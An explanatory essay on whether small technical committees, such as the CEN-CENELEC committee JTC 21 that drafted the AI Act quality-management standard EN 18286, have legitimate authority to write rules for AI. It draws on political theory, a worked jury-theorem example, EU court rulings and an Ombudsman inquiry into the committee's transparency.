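# The legitimacy of small technical committees that make rules for AI

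## What these committees are and how their rules reach everyone else

Technical committees write many of the rules that AI developers work by. Legislatures pass general laws, for example that a provider must manage risk or that a system must be robust, and committees of engineers, lawyers and company delegates settle what those words mean in practice. Some committees belong to official standards organisations, and others to associations of companies or to non-profit foundations that look after open-source software. Voters elect none of their members. A committee is legitimate if it has the right to expect others to follow its rules, and people dispute that right because many more live under the rules than help to write them.

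A recent case is EN 18286, a European standard on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. It covers topics such as governance, documentation and control over a system during its life cycle. A working group drafted it inside JTC 21, a committee that two private associations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, set up in June 2021. No parliament voted on the text, and companies do not have to use it. But on 14 October 2026, a European Commission decision on the standard took effect through the Official Journal, the EU's gazette (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). A company that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the corresponding part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, while a company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough.

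These duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Most of the duties begin in December 2027, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025). By then, compliance departments across the EU will have strong reason to work from a text that a single working group drafted.

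### Standards bodies, foundations and consortia

Standards bodies publish agreed technical specifications. They include CEN and CENELEC; the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which often work jointly; and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols. Most standards bodies have countries as members. The European Union's regulation on standardisation (2012) describes CEN and CENELEC as based on national representation, so an expert who wants to help write a European standard goes through a national institute such as Germany's DIN. Anyone can apply, though the expert's institution pays a membership fee (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024, *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*). The expert then helps draft and debate the standard, and the national institutes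 vote on it.

International associations can take part in ISO and IEC work as "liaison" organisations. Under the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), committees must treat their comments the same way as a national institute's, but liaison organisations have no vote. A technical management board at ISO/IEC considers appeals against committee decisions. Unlike the other bodies, the IETF has no formal membership and no national delegations.

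An open-source foundation is a non-profit body that governs open-source software projects or holds their assets or definitions. Anyone may use, study, change and pass on such software. The Apache Software Foundation is a long-standing example of these bodies. Anybody can send code to one of its projects, but only members of the project's management committee cast binding votes, and the committee chooses new members by inviting regular contributors to join.

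An industry consortium is an organisation that member companies fund and mostly run to agree on shared practices or specifications. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023 to work on safety practices for the most capable AI models. Outsiders can advise or criticise it, but they have no vote.

| | Standards body | Open-source foundation | Industry consortium |
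|---|---|---|---|
| Example | CEN and CENELEC | Apache Software Foundation | Frontier Model Forum |
| Who may join | Experts, through a national institute | Anyone may contribute; committees invite regular contributors to join them | Companies that develop the most capable models |
| Who votes | National institutes | Members of a project's management committee | Member companies |
| What counts as agreement | Consensus, which ballots then test | For a code change, no justified veto; for a release, a majority with at least three votes in favour | Agreement among the members |
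| Who hears appeals | A technical board | The foundation's board | The members' own board |

### What consensus means

ISO and IEC define consensus in a shared vocabulary that CEN and CENELEC also use. It requires general agreement and a process in which the committee tries to take every party's view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. There must also be no "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", in the wording of CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, a guide for national members. Unanimity, which the guide defines separately, means that nobody voted against.

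Whether a working group has consensus depends on how the words "sustained", "substantial" and "important" are read. Suppose a consumer organisation's expert objects to a clause that lets providers test their own systems. If the expert accepts a reworded clause, the working group has consensus. If the expert goes on objecting and other members take up the point, the group has to keep working. If the expert goes on objecting alone, someone must decide whether the point is substantial and whether one consumer voice is an important part of the interests concerned. In a CEN working group, the convenor, who chairs the group, makes that decision and needs the group's agreement to it. ISO/IEC rules call for a similar judgement, since a committee should not assume that a liaison organisation which withholds its full backing is in sustained opposition.

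### How a European standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. The Commission described the procedure at length to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

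The process begins when the Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or their telecommunications counterpart ETSI for standards and lists the legal requirements that the standards should cover. Before sending a request, it consults four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. For the AI Act, the Commission sent its request in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The request lists ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity. The committee, JTC 21, can add topics of its own. Gornet and Maxwell found it also working on "AI-enhanced nudging" and on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

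A working group then drafts the standard. International standards normally take precedence at this stage, and Gornet and Maxwell report that almost a third of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's come from ISO and IEC, so experts from outside Europe help write many European standards. EN 18286 was an exception. ISO and IEC already had a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but Commission officials concluded that its understanding of risk and its objective differed from the Act's, and they asked for a new text. JTC 21's working group on operational aspects drafted it, under a convenor from the small-business organisation. The consumer organisation ANEC took part from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Seven Commission officials had places in JTC 21 as observers, who explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write or vote.

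When the working group and its parent committee are satisfied with the draft, it goes out for public enquiry. The enquiry for EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025. National institutes invite comments from anyone in their country and then vote to approve, disapprove or abstain. CEN expects each institute to gather opinions through a national "mirror" committee and to cast a vote that balances them, or to abstain if there is no national agreement. Interested parties have no vote. A company, union or charity can influence the outcome through an expert in the working group and through the national committee, but in both places other people decide how much weight to give its opinion.

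The formal vote comes next, when the text is almost final. Drafters make no technical changes between the vote and publication, and they keep any technical comments for the next revision. An institute that voted yes at the enquiry should change to no only if the draft has changed substantially or an outside assessor has judged it unfit for citation. Countries' votes carry different weights. CEN's *Voting policy* also covers cases where the membership as a whole approves a draft but a designated inner group, the "Blue-type" members, rejects it. The committee then has two weeks to discuss the draft, and if the delegates on the technical board still cannot agree, the inner group's weighted vote decides. Under certain conditions the organisations may skip the formal vote, and they have departed from the normal route in other ways to speed up the delayed AI standards. The formal vote on EN 18286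 closed in June 2026.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. Adoption has consequences even before any EU institution acts, because CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires every national member to adopt a European Standard as an identical national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Danish and Portuguese firms therefore find the same text in their national catalogues.

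The Commission then assesses whether the standard does what the law and the request require. Its officials use a checklist which says, for example, that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that other people should be able to reproduce the tests. In a rehearsal in February 2025, a dozen officials read all the AI drafts and found faults, including in how detailed the technical requirements were. The Commission can refuse a standard but cannot rewrite its technical content. If a standard falls short, the Commission can consider issuing its own "common specifications". In October 2026 it proposed a package to clarify the use of that fallback and set firmer deadlines, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports. The Commission expects the package to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. Parliament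 and the member states' governments have yet to consider the package.

If the assessment goes well, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and lawyers then call the standard "cited". A member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, after which the Commission keeps, restricts or withdraws the reference.

Citation brings the presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat a system that complies with the standard as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. The presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, so a regulator who doubts the system has to prove that it does not conform. The presumption is limited to those legal requirements, so EN 18286, the only AI Act standard published as of October 2026,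 gives a provider no presumption about the quality of its training data.

Applying harmonised standards also lets providers of certain high-risk systems assess these themselves instead of paying an outside assessor. Gornet and Maxwell conclude that choosing another path is difficult if not impossible in practice. They point to the EU Court of Justice's 2012 *Fra.bo* judgment as a sign that a presumption of conformity can make a standard effectively mandatory, because every other proof of compliance costs more and takes longer. That experience comes from ordinary products such as pipes and building materials. Nobody knows yet how many AI providers will choose another path, since the main duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply.

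### Voluntary rules without a law behind them

Only harmonised standards carry the presumption. Other committee rules, including those of foundations and consortia, become hard to avoid in other ways, most commonly through procurement. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary in law, but if a ministry or hospital group accepts bids only from suppliers certified to it, every firm that wants the contract has to comply, and often its subcontractors do too.

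Market expectation works more loosely. Investors, insurers and business customers come to expect careful companies to follow a certain document, and a company that ignores it has to explain why. Gornet and Maxwell mention the AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the standards of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an engineers' association. Neither has any status under the AI Act, but if either becomes established on the market, it may influence what experts regard as the state of the art and so shape the European standards. This can also matter legally, because the Act requires providers to reduce remaining risks to a reasonable level, which depends partly on the state of the art.

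Foundations often have more direct influence because they control a shared code base. Developers around the world build AI models with PyTorch, a software library that Meta handed to a foundation in 2022. The project's maintainers decide which changes go into it, and everyone who installs the next version gets those changes. Users who object may copy the code and run a separate version, called a fork. But they must fix its bugs alone and keep it compatible with everyone else's tools, and unless many others switch to it, that work soon becomes a bigger burden than the change they objected to.

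A committee can also gain influence by defining a term. The Open Source Initiative, a small US non-profit, has maintained a definition of "open source" since 1998 and reviews software licences against it. Although it does not own the phrase, companies, funders and public bodies rely on its list of approved licences, and a developer who uses the label for software whose licence is not on the list can expect public objections. In 2024 the organisation added a definition of open source AI.

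### Why reach raises the question

Small groups often make rules without anyone questioning their right to do so. If four maintainers of a hobby project decide how contributors should format their code, or six firms agree on a file format for their own products, people who dislike the result can easily leave. Their right to make rules comes into question when leaving becomes hard, or when a rule affects people who never had the option to leave.

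EN 18286 shows that a committee's rules can gain reach without the committee growing. The standard's wording did not change between July and October 2026, but a company that followed it gained a legal advantage in October that it did not have in July. The Commission told the Ombudsman that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law only once the Official Journal publishes its reference. Even if that is the law, outsiders may have more at stake earlier, because the experts knew from the start what the Commission wanted the text for, and by the time of citation it was too late to change the wording.

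Legislatures also depend on the committees. JTC 21 missed its first deadline, April 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than lawmakers expected. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

A committee's size affects how it works. In slides that appear in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), the JTC 21 secretariat listed the large number of experts new to drafting standards among its difficulties, and noted that including many points of view takes time. The Commission defends a central role for industry on the grounds that the work needs highly technical people and that companies are the main users of the standards. Gornet and Maxwell agree that this expertise is valuable, but add that industry can use its position to steer a standards body towards its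 own preferences. People screened by a hiring system are not users of EN 18286 in the Commission's sense. They did not choose the system and will probably never see the standard, and whatever protection it gives them depends on what others argued for in the working group.

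## What would make a small expert committee's rules legitimate

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call an institution legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has that right. A committee can be legitimate in one sense but not the other. When critics and defenders of the World Trade Organization (WTO) disagree about its legitimacy, they usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, which an opinion poll would not settle.

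Research on organisations mostly studies the belief, or perceived legitimacy. Its most quoted definition comes from the sociologist Mark Suchman, who in 1995 called legitimacy "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of its society. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), which Suchman co-wrote, keeps only perceived appropriateness, because "desirable" invites confusion with status and reputation. It also separates organisations that people accept without thinking from those they have examined and found proper. Shoppers simply accept a long-standing food company, while government inspectors check it at intervals and pass it. Any acceptance that technical committees have is probably the unthinking kind, because few people outside the trade know they exist. A lack of complaints about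 JTC 21 is therefore weak evidence that the public trusts it, and no evidence that it has a right to write rules.

For Buchanan and Keohane, having that right means that people have a reason to follow the rules that does not depend on liking each one. Members of a club who have agreed to its rules have such a reason even for a rule they find silly. Suppose a compliance officer thinks that a clause on record-keeping in EN 18286 is clumsy. If JTC 21's rule-making is legitimate, the officer has a reason to follow the clause anyway while pressing for a better one. If it is not, the officer should follow the clause only if it is sensible or if ignoring it would have serious enough consequences. Buchanan and Keohane require only a moral reason to comply, or at least not to obstruct others who do. This is weaker than the strict duty to obey that philosophers usually associate with legitimate states.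 They also do not require institutions to be fully just, because people who would support only perfectly just institutions would never agree on any.

### Input, output and throughput

Political scientists usually sort the sources of legitimacy with terms from Fritz Scharpf. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf 1998) starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy ("by the people"), people should comply because the decision came from their own preferences. Under output legitimacy ("for the people"), they should comply because the decision serves their common interest and solves a problem that they could not solve alone, through the market or by voluntary cooperation. Scharpf also counts courts, individual rights and other checks under output legitimacy, since they stop officials from using public power for "the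 special interests of office holders and their clienteles".

Both arguments need a defined "people", and Scharpf worried that economic interdependence was separating the people who make a choice from the people who live with it. His example was the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French workers out of a job. A technical committee has this problem from the start. National institutes voted on EN 18286, but a developer in India who wants to sell a hiring system in Europe has no institute in that vote. Scharpf also observed that private associations can govern their members only in a limited way, either through voluntary compliance or "in the shadow of the state", where laws enforce the rules. A harmonised standard moves from voluntary compliance to this state-backed enforcement once the Official Journal cites it.

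Vivien Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argues that this scheme leaves out what happens between input and output. She calls this throughput and judges it by how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the process is. Participation and results can each make up for weakness in the other, she argues, but a well-run process rarely impresses people who dislike the result, while a corrupt or biased one can discredit both the participation and the results. One of her cases is the European Commission under Jacques Santer in the 1990s, where a commissioner gave her own dentist a contract for HIV research. The scandal overshadowed the Commission's achievements, such as preparing for the euro.

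If Schmidt is right, a committee gets little credit for careful minutes and may lose a great deal through one hidden conflict of interest. But her evidence consists of well-known scandals and concerns public perception, not whether a fair process gives a committee the right to make rules. That question is pressing for small committees because they have so little public input. Schmidt is sceptical of bodies that rely on results alone. She argues that national regulators can work without much public input because elected politicians can overrule or abolish them. EU decision rules make EU regulators much harder to overrule or abolish. A harmonised standard is somewhere in between, since EU institutions can withhold or withdraw its legal effect but cannot rewrite it.

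### A standard for bodies that nobody elects

Buchanan and Keohane argued that the consent of states is not enough to make global institutions such as the WTO and the International Monetary Fund legitimate, because many states oppress their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. They also argued that global democracy should not be a requirement, because no global public exists that could exercise it. They proposed instead a "Complex Standard" with three parts.

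An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states and meet three substantive conditions. It must not persist in violating basic human rights. It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better. Its conduct must also match its own declared procedures and goals, a condition known as institutional integrity. An institution that meets more of these conditions has a stronger claim to legitimacy, and one that fails a condition may still qualify if the alternatives are bad enough.

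Outsiders can rarely check any of this, and the last part of the standard deals with that problem. An applicant rejected by a hiring system cannot tell whether different rules for such systems would have served applicants better. But outsiders can see whether a committee answers questions and gives reasons. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car, where the buyer can reasonably assume the worst if the seller will not let a mechanic look at it. They therefore require institutions to release information that outside groups can use, and to let those groups challenge an institution's goals as well as its performance. They also insist on asking to whom an institution is accountable, pointing out that the World Bank was for decades highly accountable to its largest donor countries.

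To meet this standard of legitimacy, EN 18286 would have to serve people better than the Commission's own specifications would, or at least not clearly worse. A committee that promises to balance interests would have to show that it does. The standard is harder to apply to an industry consortium, because no democratic state has consented to it. A consortium could still have a right to govern its members, because they joined, but outsiders would have no reason to defer to it without some other argument.

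### The WTO's six principles

Professional standards writers use more modest criteria. In 2000 the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed six principles for developing international standards, which *TBT Committee Decisions and Recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) reproduces in an annex. They are transparency; openness; impartiality and consensus; effectiveness and relevance; coherence; and a "development dimension", which concerns poorer countries' ability to take part.

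*世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?*, a guide from the Chinese standards committee SAC/TC 265, prints the WTO's requirements for standardisation in English beside a Chinese translation. Under the transparency requirement, interested parties in all WTO member countries should have easy access to information about current work, proposals and final results, with enough time and opportunity to comment in writing. Under the openness requirement, membership should be open without discrimination to the relevant bodies of all WTO members, both at every stage of drafting and when the organisation sets its policy.

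These principles carry legal weight because they help to decide which standards get the special status that the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives to international standards. *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, from ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology (JTC 1), presents the two organisations' drafting rules as a way to safeguard all six principles. Weiss (2016), writing for the American standards organisation ASTM, concludes that the development process matters rather than the name of the body. That reading suits ASTM, which does not work through national delegations as ISO does.

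The principles have a clear gap as a test of legitimacy. They come from trade law and protect suppliers and countries from one another. A committee could satisfy all six without giving a seat or a representative to the people on whom companies use the product, because the "relevant bodies" of WTO members are, in practice, standards institutes and similar organizations. The principles also don't require a route of appeal.

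### Does knowing better give a right to command?

The most common defence of small committees is that their members know the subject. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, sets out the general argument: political questions have true answers, only a few people know them, and those who know them should rule, so the few should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that knowledge is so unequal. Estlund grants both points but denies that those who know the answers should therefore rule.

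In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. When people have not consented, Estlund argues, the case for someone's authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, leaving aside the crazy and the vicious. Even if the pope knows God's will, a state may not coerce atheists based on Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt the pope's expertise.

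In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan replied that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". Caplan also suspected that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. That worry is fair, since much depends on who counts as reasonable. But Estlund has another argument that relies less on the test. Education may well improve political judgement, yet educated people may also share biases that nobody has identified or can measure, and these could do more harm than the education does good. People may naturally suspect the same of an AI committee. Engineers at companies that sell hiring software know how such systems fail, but a rejected applicant can still reasonably suspect that they underrate some of the failures, and the engineers cannot dispel that suspicion by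 pointing to their knowledge.

Estlund's objection applies to coercive government, and most committees only publish documents. When a firm can easily ignore a document, the committee is like a doctor giving advice, and its expertise is a good reason to listen. The objection becomes stronger as refusing becomes harder, but it doesn't rule out all expert bodies. Estlund conceded in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that some bosses are legitimate, and he does not object in principle to appointed officials or judges having more power than other citizens. A body with the right to decide can give experts a task. Their authority then comes from that mandate and should not extend beyond it. JTC 21 has a mandate from the Commission for the ten subjects in the Commission's request, but it can only offer advice on the extra topics it chose itself, such as AI-enhanced nudging.

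### Consent when refusal is expensive

Defenders of standards bodies often reply that nobody has to adopt a standard. This argument is strong where consent exists. Scharpf traces it to a Roman law maxim that a person who has agreed to something cannot complain of injury. It works reasonably well for the companies that sit in a consortium and the institutes that vote in CEN.

Consent does less to legitimate the rules for firms that are not on the committee. Buchanan and Keohane argue that a small democratic state may be formally free to decide whether to join the WTO, but staying out would be so damaging that membership is "hardly voluntary", and consent that is not substantially voluntary cannot legitimate much. A small AI provider may be in a similar position. Suppose that following EN 18286 costs it €80,000, while designing its own quality system and proving to regulators that it is good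 enough costs €200,000. If the firm's yearly profit is €100,000, following the standard shows only that the firm chose the option it could afford. How voluntary the choice is depends on the gap between the two costs relative to what the firm can afford, which will differ from one firm to another. A bank with its own compliance department might easily be able to refuse.

Elected lawmakers passed the AI Act and chose to attach a legal advantage to harmonised standards. This gives the system a democratic foundation, and one could argue that the government's consent makes the firm's own consent unnecessary. But Buchanan and Keohane think this foundation weakens as authority passes from voters to legislators, then to officials, and then to a more distant institution, until the original vote has little influence on any particular decision. The lawmakers who approved the AI Act agreed that standards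 should exist, but EN 18286 had not been written yet.

Job applicants have consented to nothing at all, and they can refuse only by not applying.

### Results, and what the jury theorem can prove

If neither knowledge nor consent settles whether a committee's rules are legitimate, the committee can still argue that its rules turn out better than the alternatives. The most exact version of this argument comes from a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members' errors are statistically independent, then the majority is more reliable than a single member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

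If nine experts are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when at least five of them are. The chance that exactly seven are right is 36 × 0.7⁷ × 0.3² = 0.2668, where 36 is the number of ways to choose the seven. The chances for five, six, eight and nine are calculated the same way.

| Experts who are right | Ways to choose them | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 0.1715 |
| 6 | 84 | 0.2668 |
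| 7 | 36 | 0.2668 |
| 8 | 9 | 0.1556 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.0404 |
| At least 5 | | about 0.901 |

So the committee reaches the right answer about 90% of the time. In a group of 101 people who are each right 55% of the time, 55.55 will be right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. A majority needs 51, so the group fails only if the number who are right falls at least about one standard deviation below the average. It therefore succeeds about 84% of the time. The small committee is slightly more reliable than this group, but a group of 1,001 such people would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

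The experts' lead depends heavily on the independence of their judgments. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all nine share a mistaken premise, for example that the data used to test a system resemble the people it will meet in use, and that the majority is always wrong when they do. Its success rate is then 0.8 × 0.901 + 0.2 × 0, or about 72%, which is worse than that of the 101 amateurs. Even a 7% chance of a shared mistake would eliminate the lead. Adding more experts with the same training would not help much, because the group could never do better than 80%, whatever its size. The amateurs may share a mistaken premise too. The calculation supports choosing members whose mistakes differ, which will be hard if the committee is drawn from one industry.

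Estlund warns against two misreadings of the theorem. The first is to think that votes are independent whenever members make up their own minds. Two people who never speak but think alike can vote identically every time. The second is to assume that voters do better than chance. Two parties that always vote against each other cannot both be right more than half the time, and a systematic bias might make either worse than a coin flip. Estlund adds that the theorem leaves out discussion, which is most of what a committee does. If blind men each touch a different part of an elephant, each alone would vote that it is not an elephant, and so would the majority, because they would have to talk to find out that it is.

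A more basic limit is that the theorem does not apply to every question a committee votes on. Suppose the committee must decide how often a hiring system may wrongly reject a qualified applicant. With 10,000 qualified applicants, a ceiling of 2% allows 200 wrongful rejections and a ceiling of 5% allows 500, but the stricter ceiling requires employers to do more hours of human review. Experts can estimate these figures, and the theorem applies to their estimates. But they cannot measure how many hours of review it is worth spending to prevent one wrongful rejection. Employers and applicants will answer differently because the ceiling affects them differently, and it makes no sense to call a member "right 70% of the time" on that question. A vote on the ceiling adds up the interests of whoever has a seat. Estlund believes that some political decisions are more just than others, so he might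 not accept that such questions have no right answer. Even so, nobody could certify the 70% in a way that employers and applicants would both have to accept.

### Why the affected majority stays at home

Letting anyone join does not produce a balanced committee. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a large group wins a benefit, every member receives it whether or not they helped, so each has little reason to help. Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise much more easily.

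In a hypothetical case, a clause in a standard saves twenty vendors €1 million each and costs ten million job applicants €3 each in wasted time and missed chances. The clause does €30 million of harm for €20 million of benefit. Yet each vendor would gladly spend €100,000 to keep an expert on the committee for two years, while no applicant would read the draft for an afternoon to save €3. The vendors will therefore take part without the applicants, even if the committee invites both equally.

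*The New Global Rulers* (2011), by Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, is a study of ISO, IEC and the board that writes international accounting rules. They found that influence depended on technical skill and money, but also on whether a country's own institutions could gather its interests early and present one position abroad. On product standards, this gave Europe's hierarchy of national institutes an advantage over the fragmented American system. It also matters for groups such as consumers, who depend on their national committee to carry their views to the international level.

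This argument does not imply that industry always gets what it wants. Vendors disagree among themselves, and companies that buy hiring software want it to work, so commercial rivalry sometimes protects the public by accident. That protection fails where vendors and buyers both save money and only a third party is harmed, as with the wrongful rejections.

### The four features in practice

Transparency, membership, contestation and expertise can serve as tests of legitimacy only if it is clear what would pass. The tests should be stricter the more people stand to lose by refusing a rule, so a committee whose text gains legal effect has far greater obligations to outsiders than a hobby project does.

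A transparent committee publishes its drafts, the comments it receives and its reasons for rejecting any of them while the text can still change. It also publishes who its members are, who employs them and who pays for their time. Buchanan and Keohane add that information has to reach people who can use it, at a reasonable cost and in a form they can understand, so a long draft in a national reading room is of little use to a charity for job applicants. But negotiators who bargain in public tend to posture, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that some discussion may happen in private if the institution can justify it. A committee could close its meetings and still publish each side's position and the reasons for the outcome.

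A committee's membership is legitimate if the groups that bear the risk could have changed the result. Inviting them is not enough, because Olson's collective action problem means someone has to pay for consumer and worker experts to do the reading and attend the meetings. The consensus rules must also stop a chair from treating their objection as a single dissent. Finally, there must be a limit on how many seats or votes a single interest can hold, with members counted by employer rather than nationality.

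People who are affected by a rule but are not on the committee need a way to object, a deadline for the answer, and a decision-maker who did not write the rule and can send the text back. A fixed date for revision also helps, since a mistake may appear only after companies have used the standard for a year. Leaving, by using another method or copying the code, is an adequate remedy only if a person of modest means could afford to do it.

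Expertise helps make a committee's rules legitimate when the committee keeps what its members know apart from what they prefer. In the hiring example, the committee would publish its estimates of wrongful rejections and review costs at each possible ceiling, along with the evidence and any dissent, and leave the choice of ceiling to a body with a mandate to make it. If no such body will choose, the committee can at least hold a separate vote on the ceiling and record who gains and who loses from each option.

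## What courts and the European Ombudsman have required

JTC 21 does not publish its minutes, its working drafts or the names of its members. Judges can sometimes order disclosure. In 2016 and 2024 the EU Court of Justice decided some of the EU's obligations to the public when private associations write its standards. In July 2025 a campaign group asked the European Ombudsman to hold the Commission to those judgments for AI.

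### When a private text becomes law

The 2016 judgment arose from a dispute over crushed rock that Irish Asphalt supplied to James Elliott Construction for a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swells as it reacts with air and water, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. Elliott sued under an Irish sales statute that requires goods to be of merchantable quality. Because a harmonised standard covered this kind of rock, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU court, among other things, whether it had the power to interpret a text written by a private association.

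The EU court ruled in October 2016 that it could interpret CEN's rock standard. The treaties let it interpret the acts of EU institutions, and CEN is not one, but the court had already interpreted other bodies' measures when they put an EU act into effect. It found that the rock standard did so. Under the directive on construction products, a product that met the standard was presumed fit for use, and nobody could tell whether that presumption covered a given load of rock without reading the standard. The Commission had also asked for the standard, overseen its development and given it legal effect by publishing its reference. The judges concluded that such a standard forms part of EU law.

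The judges also told the Irish courts that the presumption did not bind them in deciding whether the rock was of merchantable quality. A supplier can therefore meet a harmonised standard and still lose a contract case. By the same reasoning, an employer could probably still sue over a hiring system that does not work, even if the system's provider follows EN 18286. The judges claimed the power to interpret a standard but left open whether they could strike one down.

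A passage in the judgment refers to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work and to its check on final drafts before publication. The Ombudsman later read that passage as imposing a duty on the Commission, and the Commission agreed that it has one.

### Free access to the finished text

Most European standards cost money because the national institutes get part of their income from selling them. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel from coated products. The Commission refused. Under EU law on access to documents, institutions must withhold a document if its release would undermine commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an "overriding public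 interest" in disclosure.

A lower EU court sided with the Commission in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024. Building on the rock case, it reasoned that if harmonised standards form part of EU law, the rule of law requires that everyone can read them for free. Companies need to know their obligations, and the people a law protects, such as parents buying toys, need to be able to check whether companies are following it. The court found that this public interest outweighed the commercial harm. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards, so the institutes can go on selling them.

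The ruling has applied to EN 18286 since the standard was cited in October 2026, so a job applicant can ask the Commission for the text to find out what quality management the provider of a hiring system has promised. Outsiders have the least access to a standard while experts are choosing its wording.

| Stage | What an outsider can read |
|---|---|
| The Commission plans a request | The draft request, on the Commission's website |
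| Working groups draft the standard | General news on a website and in a newsletter; no minutes, working documents or employers' names |
| Public enquiry | The full draft, through the national institutes |
| Adoption, before citation | The finished standard, usually for a price |
| After citation | The finished standard, free on request to the Commission |

The public has little time to comment at the start of the process. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Notification system* allowed about four weeks for public comments on a draft request for rail standards.

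### Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, first wrote to the European Commission in December 2024 to ask whether the secrecy around JTC 21 allowed for democratic control. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission replied that experts on the committee could read its minutes and lists of participants, but that data protection and copyright ruled out wider release. It said that anyone interested could apply to a national institute and join. It added that it was "not responsible for the content" that the standards bodies produce, or for how they produce it.

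The group also asked whether Microsoft should have hosted a full meeting of JTC 21 at its Dublin office in February 2024. Officials answered that national institutes take turns hosting and choose the venue, and that the next meeting was at the university in Bath.

In May 2025 the group sent the Commission a legal paper and asked for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which drafted EN 18286, and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. On 16 July, before it had an answer, it complained to the Ombudsman, with four demands:

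- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who draft harmonised standards.
- It should make consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- Minutes and working documents of the committees and working groups should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests of society in standard-setting.

The group used the rules for the Commission's expert groups as its model. The expert groups are panels of outside advisers who help the Commission prepare laws and policies.

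The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked the Commission thirteen questions and requested to inspect documents, including a list of members with their employers. Anjinho observed that the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to reduce risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, which would involve them in "broader discretionary choices" about how people design and use high-risk systems. She also found the Commission's disclaimer of responsibility hard to reconcile with the two judgments.

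### The Commission's answer and the confidentiality rules

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission conceded that it has a duty of detailed monitoring, but said that the complainant had quoted its earlier statement incompletely. It listed steps it said it had taken since the rock judgment, including a new template for requests, guidance for the officials who check standards, and a handbook on standardisation. The handbook's reference number dates it to 2015, a year before the judgment, so it is weak evidence of a response to the judgment. The request for AI standards contains a firmer obligation, requiring CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they have brought in small firms and civil society.

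Some of this oversight relies on self-reporting by the standards bodies. Much of the information in CEN's yearly report on how it applies the EU's standardisation regulation comes from an online survey of its members.

The reply also set out the confidentiality rules. Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. A code of conduct, which the chair presents at the start of each meeting, forbids participants to reveal who said something or who employs that person, unless the official minutes already contain the information or the person agrees. Members cannot easily find out who employs an expert either, because the only affiliation their shared online platform shows is the national institute that appointed the expert. An expert from Germany appears as DIN's nominee whether a university or a software company pays the salary.

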